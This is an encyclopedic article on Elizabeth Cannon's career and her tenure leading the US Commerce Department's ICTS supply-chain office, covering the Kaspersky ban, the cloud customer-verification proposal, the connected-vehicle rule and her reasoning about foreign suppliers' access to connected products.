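# Elizabeth Cannon and the US Commerce Department's technology supply-chain office

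## Her career before 2024 and the office she was hired to lead

Elizabeth "Liz" Cannon is an American national-security lawyer. From 22 January 2024 until early 2026, she was the first executive director of the US Commerce Department's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS). Through this office, the department can stop Americans from buying, importing or using hardware, software or services whose makers answer to foreign adversaries, such as the governments of China and Russia, or allow these transactions with conditions. The best-known rule of her tenure covers connected vehicles, which are road vehicles with built-in systems that exchange data with outside networks or devices.

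OICTS belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, the rules on which American goods and technology may go abroad. Before joining OICTS, Cannon had spent eleven years at the Justice Department, five of them supervising criminal cases against people and companies that broke export and sanctions law, and had then advised Microsoft on the same subjects. Her new job dealt instead with foreign technology coming into the United States.

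### The 2019 order and its test

The office's main power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Donald Trump signed on 15 May 2019 and the Federal Register (2019) published two days later. The order declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in information and communications technology and services (ICTS), meaning hardware, software and services that process, store or transmit data. Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows a president who has declared an emergency over an unusual foreign threat to regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Presidents extended the emergency every year from 2020 to 2024, and a further notice followed in May 2026.

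Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce may prohibit a transaction after making two findings. One is that someone owned, controlled or directed by a foreign adversary, or subject to its jurisdiction, designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. The jurisdiction criterion includes private companies with no state shareholder if an adversary's laws bind them. The order defines a foreign adversary as any foreign government or private person whose conduct, over a long period or in serious instances, has significantly harmed US security. Commerce's regulations apply this definition by listing specific governments, including China's and Russia's.

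The other finding concerns risk, and any one of three kinds will do:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- some other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

Commerce refers to all three as "undue or unacceptable risk". The order defines neither adjective, and the last category is open-ended, so the Secretary has broad discretion. The main check inside the government is that the Secretary must consult nine other officials before prohibiting anything. They include the Secretaries of Defense, State and the Treasury, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

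The order also gives the Secretary much broader power than a case-by-case veto would. The Secretary can act against transactions already under contract, and against whole classes of transactions as well as single ones. This is why the office can write a rule for every car on the market in addition to reviewing individual deals.

### The gap it was meant to fill

Other parts of the government already screened foreign technology. In a June 2026 interview with The Wire China, a business publication, Cannon said that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) looks largely at investment in the country, while the Federal Acquisition Security Council looks at risks in the government's own supply chain. She argued that "there was no authority that could look broadly" across commercial technology, decide that something in it was a national-security risk and then act.

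For example, if a Chinese company wants to buy an American software firm, CFIUS can examine the purchase. If a federal agency wants to install Chinese networking equipment, that is a matter for the acquisition council. The 2019 order covers sales of the same equipment to an American hospital, port or household, which involve neither foreign investment in the United States nor a federal purchase.

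This account, from a former director explaining why her own office was necessary, is slightly oversimplified. In the same interview, Cannon noted that the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, had recently restricted foreign drones and routers, which are also commercial products. Her argument is stronger as a claim about breadth, because other agencies could cover only some products or buyers, while Commerce could in principle cover any of them if the supplier had the necessary tie to a foreign adversary.

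### From referral to decision

Trump's order gave Commerce 150 days, until October 2019, to publish rules. The department issued a proposal that November and did not put procedures in place until 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Even then, it issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency finishes answering public comments. Commerce recounted this history in the final rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 6 December 2024, almost a year into Cannon's tenure.

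In the interim rule, Commerce also specified that "transaction" covers cloud computing services and continuing activities such as software updates, repairs, data transmission and the hosting of apps for download. A company that bought a foreign product years ago can therefore be carrying out a transaction each time the product updates.

A review under these procedures starts when another agency refers a transaction to Commerce or Commerce opens a case itself. The department makes an initial review and consults the other agencies. If the Secretary concludes that the transaction does not meet the test, the review closes, though new information can reopen it. If the Secretary concludes that it does, *15 C.F.R. § 791.105* requires a written initial determination, signed and dated by the Secretary, that explains why. The determination also includes a proposal, usually for a ban or a set of conditions.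 The companies may respond with further information or offer remedies, and a second round of consultation follows.

Under the 2024 version of *15 C.F.R. § 791.109*, the Secretary could make a final determination to prohibit a transaction, allow it, or allow it on negotiated conditions, which the regulations call mitigation. The Secretary had 180 days from accepting a case to decide, but could extend the deadline by stating in writing that more time was necessary.

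The December 2024 rule, which took effect on 4 February 2025, kept this basic sequence and tightened parts of it. For example, agency heads now have 21 days to comment on an initial determination, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Final Rule on ICTS Supply Chain Review Procedures*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR 791.109* (2024), the Secretary must publish every final prohibition but can generally choose whether to publish a decision to allow a transaction on conditions. A count of published decisions can therefore miss cases that ended in a private agreement.

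### Apps, cloud customers and AI training

Three later orders added to the program. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14034, issued in June 2021, dealt with connected software applications, in practice apps that collect Americans' data and have ties to a foreign adversary. Commerce implemented it in June 2023 by adding factors to weigh when it reviews such apps, but kept the test of undue or unacceptable risk.

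The other two orders address foreigners' use of American technology, while the 2019 order addresses Americans' use of foreign technology. Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, concerns infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet. Because hackers abroad had been renting American servers for their attacks, the order directed Commerce to propose "know your customer" rules requiring American cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers are. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, extended the idea to artificial intelligence by calling for cloud companies to keep records when a foreign person used their machines to train certain large AI models. The same office became responsible for both foreign technology and cloud services, and a proposed cloud rule was among the first matters it handled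 under Cannon.

### When the office began

OICTS dates from Trump's first term, 2022 or 2023, depending on what counts as its start. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) explains the different dates. Cannon signed this procedural notice in July 2024 to move the program's regulations into the bureau's part of the federal rulebook.

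The legal power and the first procedures date from Trump's first term, when the Office of the Secretary of Commerce ran the program and there was no separate office. Commerce established OICTS within BIS on 15 March 2022, in line with the appropriations act for fiscal year 2022. The notice that gives this date also dates the office's establishment to June 2023, when the Secretary handed responsibility for the two supply-chain orders to the bureau's leadership and put an executive director in charge, reporting to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security.

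The two dates refer to different events. The office was created within BIS in March 2022, and it received its delegated powers and the structure that Cannon inherited in June 2023. The December 2024 rule uses the 2022 date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Announces Appointment Of Elizabeth “Liz” Cannon As Executive Director* (2024) also uses it, though more loosely, in stating that the program "became a mission of BIS in 2022". The safest summary is that the authority dates from 2019, the office from 2022 and its first executive director from January 2024.

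Trisha Anderson, a former FBI and Justice Department lawyer who became Commerce's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Intelligence and Security, was among those who ran the program before Cannon arrived. According to her undated biography at PLI, a provider of legal training, she led the office responsible for the supply-chain orders and for customer checks at cloud companies. The biography includes the June 2021 order on apps but not the October 2023 order on AI, which suggests that it describes the years between. It is unclear whether Anderson was still in charge when Cannon arrived. Cannon told The Wire China that an investigation of the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky had already been going for several months by then.

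### Cannon's route to the job

Nearly all the public accounts of Cannon's career come from her employers, including the BIS announcement and *Elizabeth Cannon*, the profile at Hogan Lovells, the law firm where she is now a partner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2026 speaker page, also titled *Elizabeth Cannon*, repeats the BIS text almost word for word, including a misplaced "the" before the name of her Microsoft team, so it is not independent confirmation. These pages are good evidence of her degrees and job titles, which would be easy to check and are therefore unlikely to be invented. They are weaker evidence of how well she did the jobs, since an employer writes such a page to present its hire favorably.

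She earned a bachelor's degree in commerce from the University of Virginia in 2000 and a law degree, cum laude, from New York University in 2006. She then joined an international law firm, which Edwards (2024), in *Elizabeth Cannon Named ICT Office Head*, identified as Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher. Her work there included internal investigations and corporate monitorships involving sanctions, export controls and foreign bribery. In a monitorship, an outside lawyer checks that a company is keeping its promises to the government.

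From there she went to the Justice Department's National Security Division for eleven years, first as a trial attorney and then, for five years, as deputy chief for export controls and sanctions. BIS and Hogan Lovells both say she supervised all the country's criminal cases in that field. Local US attorneys' offices bring most federal prosecutions, but when a case affects national security, a Department of Justice manual requires the head of the National Security Division, or someone higher, to supervise it. The division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section does much of that supervising. As a deputy chief in that section, Cannon oversaw cases that prosecutors elsewhere were running and took a direct part in some of them.

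Three Justice Department press releases name her, each alongside a prosecutor from a local office. They are better evidence than the biographies because they concern particular cases and the department issued them at the time.

The earliest source, the Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* (2017), lists "Deputy Chief Elizabeth Cannon" as one of two prosecutors. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had shipped American-made items worth about $32 million to Iran over six years without licences. It planned to use "isolation companies" to hide its role, and it resumed the shipments during the investigation. It also misled its own lawyers, who unknowingly passed false assurances to the government, and assigned about 13 employees to remove the evidence from its databases. ZTE agreed to pay $892 million to the Justice, Commerce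 and Treasury Departments, and another $300 million if it broke its settlement with BIS. The first charge was conspiracy to violate IEEPA, the statute behind the 2019 order that Cannon would later administer.

Airbus, the European aircraft maker, came next, in 2020. Most of the money reported in the Department of Justice's *Airbus Agrees to Pay over $3.9 Billion in Global Penalties* settled bribery cases, which French, British and other American prosecutors handled. Cannon's section dealt with Airbus's failure to tell the State Department about commissions it had paid on arms sales, for which the company forfeited 50 million euros, or about $55 million.

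The smallest of these cases, involving the German software company SAP, was the closest to her later work. The Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, from 2021, names her as one of three lawyers who oversaw the investigation and negotiated the outcome. SAP and its partners had released American software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times, and its cloud businesses had let some 2,360 Iranian users reach servers in the United States. SAP reported itself, spent more than $27 million on fixing its controls and avoided prosecution, paying just over $8 million in combined penalties. OICTS also has to consider downloads, patches and remote access to servers, but with the foreign party as supplier.

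All three are corporate cases about exports. According to the biographies, Cannon also prosecuted espionage, economic espionage, computer crime and the mishandling of classified information, but they give only these categories and no defendants' names. She told The Wire China that many of her cases at the department involved China and the defendant often had some tie to the Chinese government.

The biographies don't say when Cannon moved to Microsoft, but the releases show that she was deputy chief by 2017 and still held the post in 2021. Five years in the role would put the move in 2021 or 2022. As Microsoft's senior corporate counsel for global trade, she followed export controls, sanctions and other trade-security policy, and oversaw the company's Risk Intelligence Group, which carries out trade-related investigations. She also co-chaired a conference of trade lawyers, according to the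 American Conference Institute's *Speakers Hall of Fame*. Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, so she came to Commerce from a company that the proposed customer checks would directly affect.

She joined BIS as a career official, a civil servant hired on merit who normally stays when administrations change. However, she reported directly to a political appointee, Under Secretary Alan Estevez. In the bureau's announcement, she promised to protect the country's information and communications systems through "an open and collaborative process".

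## What the office did under her: rules, decisions and staff

Cannon ran OICTS for a year under Biden and about thirteen months under Trump. The office took all its main public actions during the Biden year. She inherited two of them, a case against Kaspersky and a proposal on cloud computing, and oversaw every stage of the connected-vehicle rule.

### The Kaspersky ban

On 20 June 2024, Commerce announced that it was banning the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky from supplying antivirus software to Americans. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called this the department's first use of its ICTS powers. The government had ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products in 2017, so the new ban mainly affected private buyers.

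The Kaspersky ban took effect in two steps. From 20 July 2024, the company could make no new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From 29 September, it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its Kaspersky Security Network, which collects data about suspicious files from users' machines, in the United States. Reselling the software or building it into other companies' products became illegal the same day. Customers could legally keep using the software, but it would soon be of little use because antivirus programs need constant updates to recognize new threats. The ban did not cover training, consulting and threat reports that were purely informational.

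The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) shows how Commerce applied the two-part test in the 2019 order. Kaspersky easily met the foreign-adversary part. Its founder and majority owner lives in Russia, a Russian company holds the rights to its software, and Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service.

Commerce saw a risk because antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and can reach everything on the device. It reasoned that Kaspersky's engineers could therefore copy files, install malicious code or withhold updates from chosen customers, and that the Russian government could compel them to. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and add technical safeguards, but Commerce rejected the offer because engineers in Russia would still have had access.

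Commerce did not need proof that Kaspersky had already misused its software. On the same day, BIS used its separate export-control powers to add three Kaspersky companies to a list of restricted foreign parties, accusing them of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. Commerce's detailed answers to Kaspersky's arguments are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot check how well it dealt with the proposed safeguards.

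Most of the investigation took place before Cannon arrived. The Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. Commerce issued a subpoena in May 2022 and served its initial determination on 5 October 2023. Kaspersky sent its last written submission on 12 January 2024, ten days before she started. The final decision came more than two years after the subpoena, compared with the usual 180 days.

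Cannon told The Wire China that her first priority was to get an action "across the finish line", and that the office had struggled to finalize this one, which she described as "largely low hanging fruit". She said the investigation had been going for "several months", which understates its length by about two years but roughly matches the time since the initial determination. She can fairly take credit for completing the action, which Raimondo signed on 14 June 2024, but not for building the case.

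### The cloud proposal

Commerce's proposed rule for cloud companies was also essentially complete when Cannon arrived. The department published it on 29 January 2024, a week after she started, but the docket number begins with 240119, which suggests a date of 19 January, before her first day. The department had asked for public views on the idea in September 2021 and received 21 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

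It had three main parts:

- American cloud providers would verify the identity of their foreign customers, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.
- Providers would report to Commerce when they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could allow it to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking.
- The Secretary could order providers to refuse or restrict accounts, either for a foreign person with a pattern of abuse or for customers in a country where many people misused American servers.

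If a foreign company rented thousands of processors from an American provider to train such a model, the provider would check the company's identity when it opened the account, then tell Commerce who the company was and that the training run existed. If the company rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would report to the provider, which would pass the report on to Commerce. The customer would not need a licence. Providers could be exempted from the identity checks if they showed that they followed good security practices against abuse.

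The parts rested on two presidential orders. Trump's 2021 order called for the checks on direct customers and the power to restrict accounts. Biden's 2023 order on AI called for the AI reports and the checks by resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the original basis for the reports and reseller checks but not for the rest. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security still listed the 2021 order on the office's web page.

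Commerce does not appear to have finalized the cloud rule it proposed in 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule or withdrawal notice has come to light since. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the 2024 text never required cloud companies to check customers or report training runs.

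### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Nine months after Cannon left, BIS issued a rule on a related problem. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centers in other countries that had bought the same chips. Many lawmakers regarded this as a loophole, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026).

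The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to some overseas data centers. The sender needs one if it knows that the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Data centers that already supply more than this to such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

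To comply, exporters and data centers have to find out who is using the machines. The new rule resembles the 2024 cloud proposal in this respect but does not replace any part of it. The rule amends the export-control regulations, while the proposal relied on emergency powers to regulate American cloud companies. The new rule does not cover a hacker abroad who rents an ordinary server in Virginia, the kind of customer who prompted the 2021 order, because nobody has exported an advanced chip.

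The Biden-era measure that BIS formally rescinded in the same document was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips from January 2025. The remote-access rule does not seem to be OICTS's work either. BIS said in its *News and Updates* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed that rule.

### The connected-vehicle rule

The vehicle rule is the strongest evidence of Cannon's own influence, because all three of its stages fall within her tenure. Her law firm, Hogan Lovells, says she led the rule's development. The dates are consistent with this, but BIS published the advance notice on 1 March 2024, less than six weeks after she started, so others had probably done some of the groundwork.

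Carmakers, parts suppliers, two foreign governments, nonprofits and individuals sent BIS 57 comments on the notice. The proposed rule of 26 September 2024, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), summarized them. Commenters generally accepted that compromised technology in cars was a risk, but they wanted a clearer ownership test and plenty of time to find new suppliers. The public had until 28 October to comment on the proposed rule. BIS announced the final rule on 14 January 2025, six days before Biden left office, and it took effect on 17 March, under Trump.

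The final rule applies to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds and covers two systems, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025). The vehicle connectivity system lets a car communicate with the outside world and includes the telematics control unit and the cellular, satellite, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules. The rule covers this system's hardware and software. It covers only the software of the automated driving system, which lets a highly autonomous car operate without a driver. Chinese-made seats, brakes and hardware used only for automated driving do not trigger the ban.

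This rule uses the ownership test from the 2019 order, so it covers suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction even without state ownership. Commerce's list of foreign adversaries at the time also included Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. BIS limited this rule to China, including Hong Kong, and Russia because of their laws and their present and expected role in the car industry.

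The bans begin at different times:

| What the rule prohibits | When the ban begins |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with connectivity or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers linked to China or Russia, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware linked to China or Russia, or cars containing it | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

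The ban on manufacturers goes furthest because, in effect, it bars Chinese brands from selling ordinary new passenger cars in the United States. It applies to new cars that contain the covered systems, and BIS believed that nearly every new vehicle sold in the country would meet its definition of a connected vehicle. Cannon told The Wire China that a Chinese company's cars would not comply even if another firm had made the connectivity systems, because the Chinese company would have access to them before the sale.

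Importers and manufacturers covered by the rule must certify each year, in a Declaration of Conformity, that they are complying. They must file it at least 60 days before the import or first sale, according to *Regulating Autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. A company that is unsure whether a deal is legal can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS can also issue general authorizations for whole types of lower-risk transactions. A company needs a specific authorization for any other transaction the rule prohibits, and to get one it must show that it has dealt with the risk or can do so.

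An American carmaker might build a 2027-model car in Shanghai with a South Korean cellular module and software from Michigan. Even though neither has a Chinese supplier, the car would be a problem because the factory operates under Chinese law and handles these systems before the car leaves. Cannon said the office intended to capture American manufacturers in this position. She said the company could not sell the car in the United States without a specific authorization, and that Commerce might attach conditions, such as who installs and updates the software.

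If the company moved production to Ohio, the origin of each covered part would matter instead of the factory's location. A 2028 model built in Ohio could contain a Chinese-made cellular module, because the hardware ban starts with the 2030 model year, but it could not use Chinese connectivity software.

### Drones, trucks and buses

Cannon said that after the Kaspersky case, the office chose several priority areas: connected vehicles, autonomous systems and robotics, mobile network hardware, and energy generation and storage. Of these, only connected vehicles had a final rule by the time she left.

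Commerce opened a rulemaking on drones in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In *Commerce Rings in New Year with Proposed Rulemaking on Drones*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected action on data centers and satellite technology to follow, and noted reports of coming action on Chinese routers. Commerce dropped the drone plan a year later. In *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say*, Freifeld and Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters on 23 January that it did so shortly before news of Cannon's departure.

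The September 2024 draft of the vehicle rule covered buses and trucks up to the heaviest class, but BIS removed them from the final version, citing the complexity of the commercial supply chain. It called the threat from foreign adversaries in that supply chain "acute" and promised a separate rulemaking "in the near future". A year later, Freifeld and Shepardson reported that the office had still issued no regulations for medium and heavy trucks.

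The bureau's announcements for the second half of 2025 and early 2026 cover export rules, penalties and tariffs, but no new ICTS actions. Cannon told The Wire China that OICTS had taken no "new big public actions" under Trump. She and the administration have given different accounts of the events around her departure. Whichever is right, the office completed its last major rule in her first year and none in her second.

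### Staff, money and cases

The only staff figure found for OICTS comes from Hogan Lovells, which says Cannon "built and led" an "85-person multidisciplinary team". That size is plausible for an office that had to review companies and regulate an industry, and that by January 2025 also had a Compliance and Adjudication Division to answer carmakers' questions. But the firm does not date the figure or say whether it includes contractors. Without the number of people already there in January 2024, it is also impossible to tell how much of the team she built.

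No separate budget for OICTS could be found, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's requests for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 combine export controls with the ICTS program. In the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Trump administration requested $303 million for the whole bureau and called the increase the largest in the bureau's history. For fiscal year 2027, the bureau sought $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The request included 290 more export enforcement agents and 38 engineers to support export licensing and criminal cases.

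Cannon said in a June 2026 interview that BIS had lost "a tremendous number of people" over the previous year and a half, and that the losses were affecting its work. She did not say how many people had left BIS or her own office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on the bureau's budget and the ICTS office on 14 July 2026, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter on vehicle policy from the law firm Venable.

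No count has been found of the transactions that OICTS reviewed either, or of the specific authorizations it granted to carmakers. The Kaspersky case was numbered ICTS-2021-002, which suggests at least one other case that year but doesn't show the total. No second final determination has been found, but Kaspersky may not have been the office's only serious case, since settlements can stay private.

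The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the vehicle rule in January 2025. GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) is the review that the law requires for every major new regulation, not an audit of the office's performance.

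## How she has explained the risks, in her own words

Cannon argued for restricting foreign technology while in office in 2024 and 2025, and again as a private lawyer in 2026. Many of her published remarks from office are brief and formulaic. She called the drone notice of January 2025 "a crucial step", according to WorldECR (2025). She said that without the vehicle rule the country would be "leaving an open door for foreign adversaries", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces Proposed Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2024). She said more to Reuters in September 2024 and to a drone-industry audience in July 2025.

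Cannon gave her fullest explanation of the risks after she left the Commerce Department, in The Wire China's *Liz Cannon on How the U.S. Government Considers Chinese Tech* (7 June 2026). By then she was advising companies on supply-chain risk at Hogan Lovells and no longer had to speak for the government. The interview is the best guide to her reasoning, though hindsight may have changed some of it.

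She also appeared in May 2024 on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. *Protecting Information and Communications Technology and Services* (Orpett, Van Grack and colleagues, 2024) lists port cranes, TikTok, AI and connected vehicles as things her office might regulate, and describes a conversation about whom the office regulates and how it sets priorities. Morrison Foerster (2024), which co-sponsored the series, adds that she discussed cloud infrastructure. Neither summary quotes her, so they are evidence of what she discussed but not of her opinions.

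### Access that comes with the product

Cannon's central argument is about the company that supplies a product, not an outsider who breaks into it. She made the argument in pieces during the interview with The Wire China, and put together it runs as follows:

1. The supplier of a connected product can reach its data and systems in the ordinary course of business.
2. Some governments can compel their suppliers to use that access. Cannon said China's cybersecurity and national-security laws often give its government "unfettered access" to companies operating there.
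3. Cybersecurity standards can provide strong defenses against hackers, but they don't address a supplier who already has access. In her words, this access is "not a bug, it's a feature".
4. A product can therefore meet good technical standards and still be a risk, so the government has to consider who supplies it.

A well-designed car checks that each software update comes from its manufacturer and rejects forgeries. But if a government orders the manufacturer to send a harmful update, the update passes the check and the car installs it.

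On this reasoning, where a company operates can matter more than its nationality. Cannon told Reuters in September 2024 that she expected the draft rule to cover "any vehicle that is manufactured in China and sold in the US", including those of General Motors and Ford. Reuters' *New US rule would require GM, Ford to halt imports of cars* (2024) also reported that the draft would probably ban software that a team in China wrote for a Chinese carmaker, but allow software that Chinese employees wrote in another country for a non-Chinese company.

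The argument shows what a supplier could do under pressure, but not how likely that is. China's commerce ministry said the American proposal had "no factual basis", according to AFP's *Beijing 'firmly opposes' US ban of Chinese tech from connected vehicles* (2024). In the interview, Cannon gave no example of Beijing using a car to spy on Americans or harm them, though, as in the Kaspersky case, Commerce did not legally need one. Still, likelihood matters when a government decides how much cost to impose on carmakers and buyers, and she offered no estimate. If she had seen classified evidence, she could not have discussed it.

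### Data collection, AI and remote disabling

Cannon described two harms that could follow from a supplier's access. At the July 2025 drone talk, she said the vehicle rule addressed the exploitation of personal data, such as location or facial recognition, and remote control of the vehicle (McNabb, 2025, *Commerce Department Eyes Targeted Restrictions on Chinese Drones*). She gave the same two reasons in more detail a year later.

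Cannon has said that a connected car may monitor whether the driver is awake, listen in the cabin for voice commands, and record the streets and buildings it passes. If someone drives it to a sensitive facility, it collects information there too. She also said that autonomous vehicles constantly scan the driver's retina. She was probably speaking loosely, since driver-monitoring systems generally use a camera to follow the eyes and eyelids.

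She argued that Chinese intelligence could search this data for people of interest, compile dossiers on them, and approach or compromise them. For instance, a car's location history might show that its owner works at a weapons laboratory and has begun visiting a debt counselor.

She was also concerned that data could help an adversary improve its AI. She said more data would help such systems "better understand the world" and give more accurate responses. She did not say how much American data would add to what Chinese companies already have. She said Chinese electric cars had won a large share of the world market by early 2024, so their makers could collect plenty of driving data without entering the United States. The dossier argument is stronger, because data from drivers elsewhere can't replace data about particular Americans. In the interview and her official statements, she did not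 discuss AI safety, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or loss of human control over AI.

Cannon said the problem of vehicles being disabled had recently "played out" with Chinese electric buses in Europe. She did not name the countries or say that anyone had stopped a bus, and her next sentence concerned only "the ability to disable the vehicle". She feared that China could use this ability "at opportune times" once its cars were common on American roads. The danger grows with the number of cars, because stopping hundreds of thousands during a military crisis could block roads across the country.

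Cannon told The Wire China that the United States had no Chinese passenger electric vehicles at the start of 2024, and that it was better to write a rule before they arrived. There were none from Chinese brands such as BYD, but Reuters reported that Americans could already buy four Chinese models, including the Polestar 2, an electric car from an affiliate of the Chinese carmaker Geely.

Cannon has similar worries about other equipment. She called China's involvement in the power grid through inverters "a real concern". Inverters convert the current from solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses, so someone who could switch off many of them at once might disrupt the power supply. She also saw "a real problem" if critical infrastructure came to rely on Chinese robots. She did not describe either danger in detail.

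She would not say that Chinese companies should never take part in particular sectors. She judged investments by how much control the investor gets, and saw very little risk in truly passive ones. This question affected the Italian tiremaker Pirelli, which warned that one of its products risked a ban because of a large Chinese shareholder, according to Eckert in *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*. Italy's government responded by limiting how many board members the shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would make the product in the United States.

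### Narrow rules and early warning

The supplier-access argument could apply to almost any connected product from China. In office, Cannon limited how widely she applied it by favoring rules that covered the most sensitive parts of a product and gave industry time to comment and adapt. When the vehicle rule became final in January 2025, she said it reflected "significant stakeholder feedback" and protected national security "while reducing unintended impacts", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

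Others support her account of the consultation. The R Street Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, called public comments "pivotal" in shaping the draft. Fortnam (2025), in *BIS makes flurry of changes to Chinese, Russian connected vehicle ban*, reported that the final version allowed some leniency on deadlines. In the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on Commerce Connected Vehicles Final Rule*, carmakers called the process "thorough and consultative" and said that changing their supply chain "can't happen overnight".

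Industry approval is good evidence that Cannon listened to companies, but weaker evidence that the rule deals with the danger quickly enough. Carmakers can keep installing Chinese connectivity hardware for several model years after the software ban begins, and those cars will stay on the road long afterwards. At the drone talk, she justified phased deadlines by saying that industry needs time to adjust and alternative suppliers need time to grow.

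#### The harder case of drones

Commercial UAV News reported that Cannon used the vehicle rule to explain how similar rules could work for commercial drones. But Chinese drones were already widespread in the United States, so she could not act before they arrived. Sellers also shipped many directly to consumers. She said imports worth less than $800 were hard to track because they did not face the same reporting requirements as more valuable ones.

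McNabb, whose report mostly paraphrases her, described the plan she was considering:

- Commerce would restrict particular software or communications parts where possible, instead of banning whole product lines.
- It might start with larger drones, because they pass through formal import channels and often work on critical infrastructure.
- It would phase in the deadlines, and take public comments even if it used an interim final rule to act sooner.

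Under this plan, Commerce might restrict a large drone for inspecting power lines before a hobbyist's camera drone. Cannon acknowledged that drones of every size carried security risks, so starting with the larger ones would have been partly a choice about what Commerce could enforce.

A banned company might also move its assets into a new legal entity and keep selling. Cannon said regulators were developing ways to recognize such a company's products through hardware analysis and software markers. Because Commerce later dropped the drone plan, her approach was never tested in practice.

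#### Telling Beijing first

In the 2026 interview, Cannon said the slow rulemaking process served a diplomatic purpose. China learned from the advance notice which technology interested her office, and the proposed rule gave it another warning and a chance to object. Shortly before the final vehicle rule, American officials spoke privately with the Chinese side to explain what they were doing and why. They also pointed out that China restricts American companies in many of the same technologies.

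China objected publicly, but Cannon said its response was not severe. She believed the preparation had worked "fairly effectively". The preparation may have helped, but China also had little to lose, since its brands sold almost no passenger cars in the United States. A rule against a product that Chinese companies already sold there in large numbers, such as drones, would have been a better test.

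### Building cars with a Chinese partner

Cannon does not think her argument requires keeping Chinese carmakers out entirely. When The Wire China asked whether BYD could open a factory in Alabama, she said it would need a joint venture or other agreement with an American carmaker. BYD could build the frame and other non-sensitive parts, then hand the vehicle over to the American company, which would install the sensitive systems, monitor them and send the updates.

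If the American partner installs the connectivity system last and controls the updates, BYD has much less opportunity to tamper with it. Commerce would still have to decide which parts are sensitive, which is difficult because software also runs a modern car's battery and motors.

The proposal fits her current work, since companies seeking such arrangements would need legal advice. But she was open to conditions long before she joined a law firm. In September 2024, she told Reuters that she expected companies like Volvo Cars, which Geely controls, to discuss ways to "mitigate the risk", and that Commerce could authorize their sales.

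Volvo said in May 2026 that it had received an authorization. Ford has applied for one to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, because workers in China install its American software. Eckert described the process as "complex and opaque" and noted that Commerce doesn't publish applications or decisions. Volvo's approval supports Cannon's claim that Chinese ownership doesn't have to end a company's sales, but outsiders can't check whether the conditions would stop a supplier from misusing its access.

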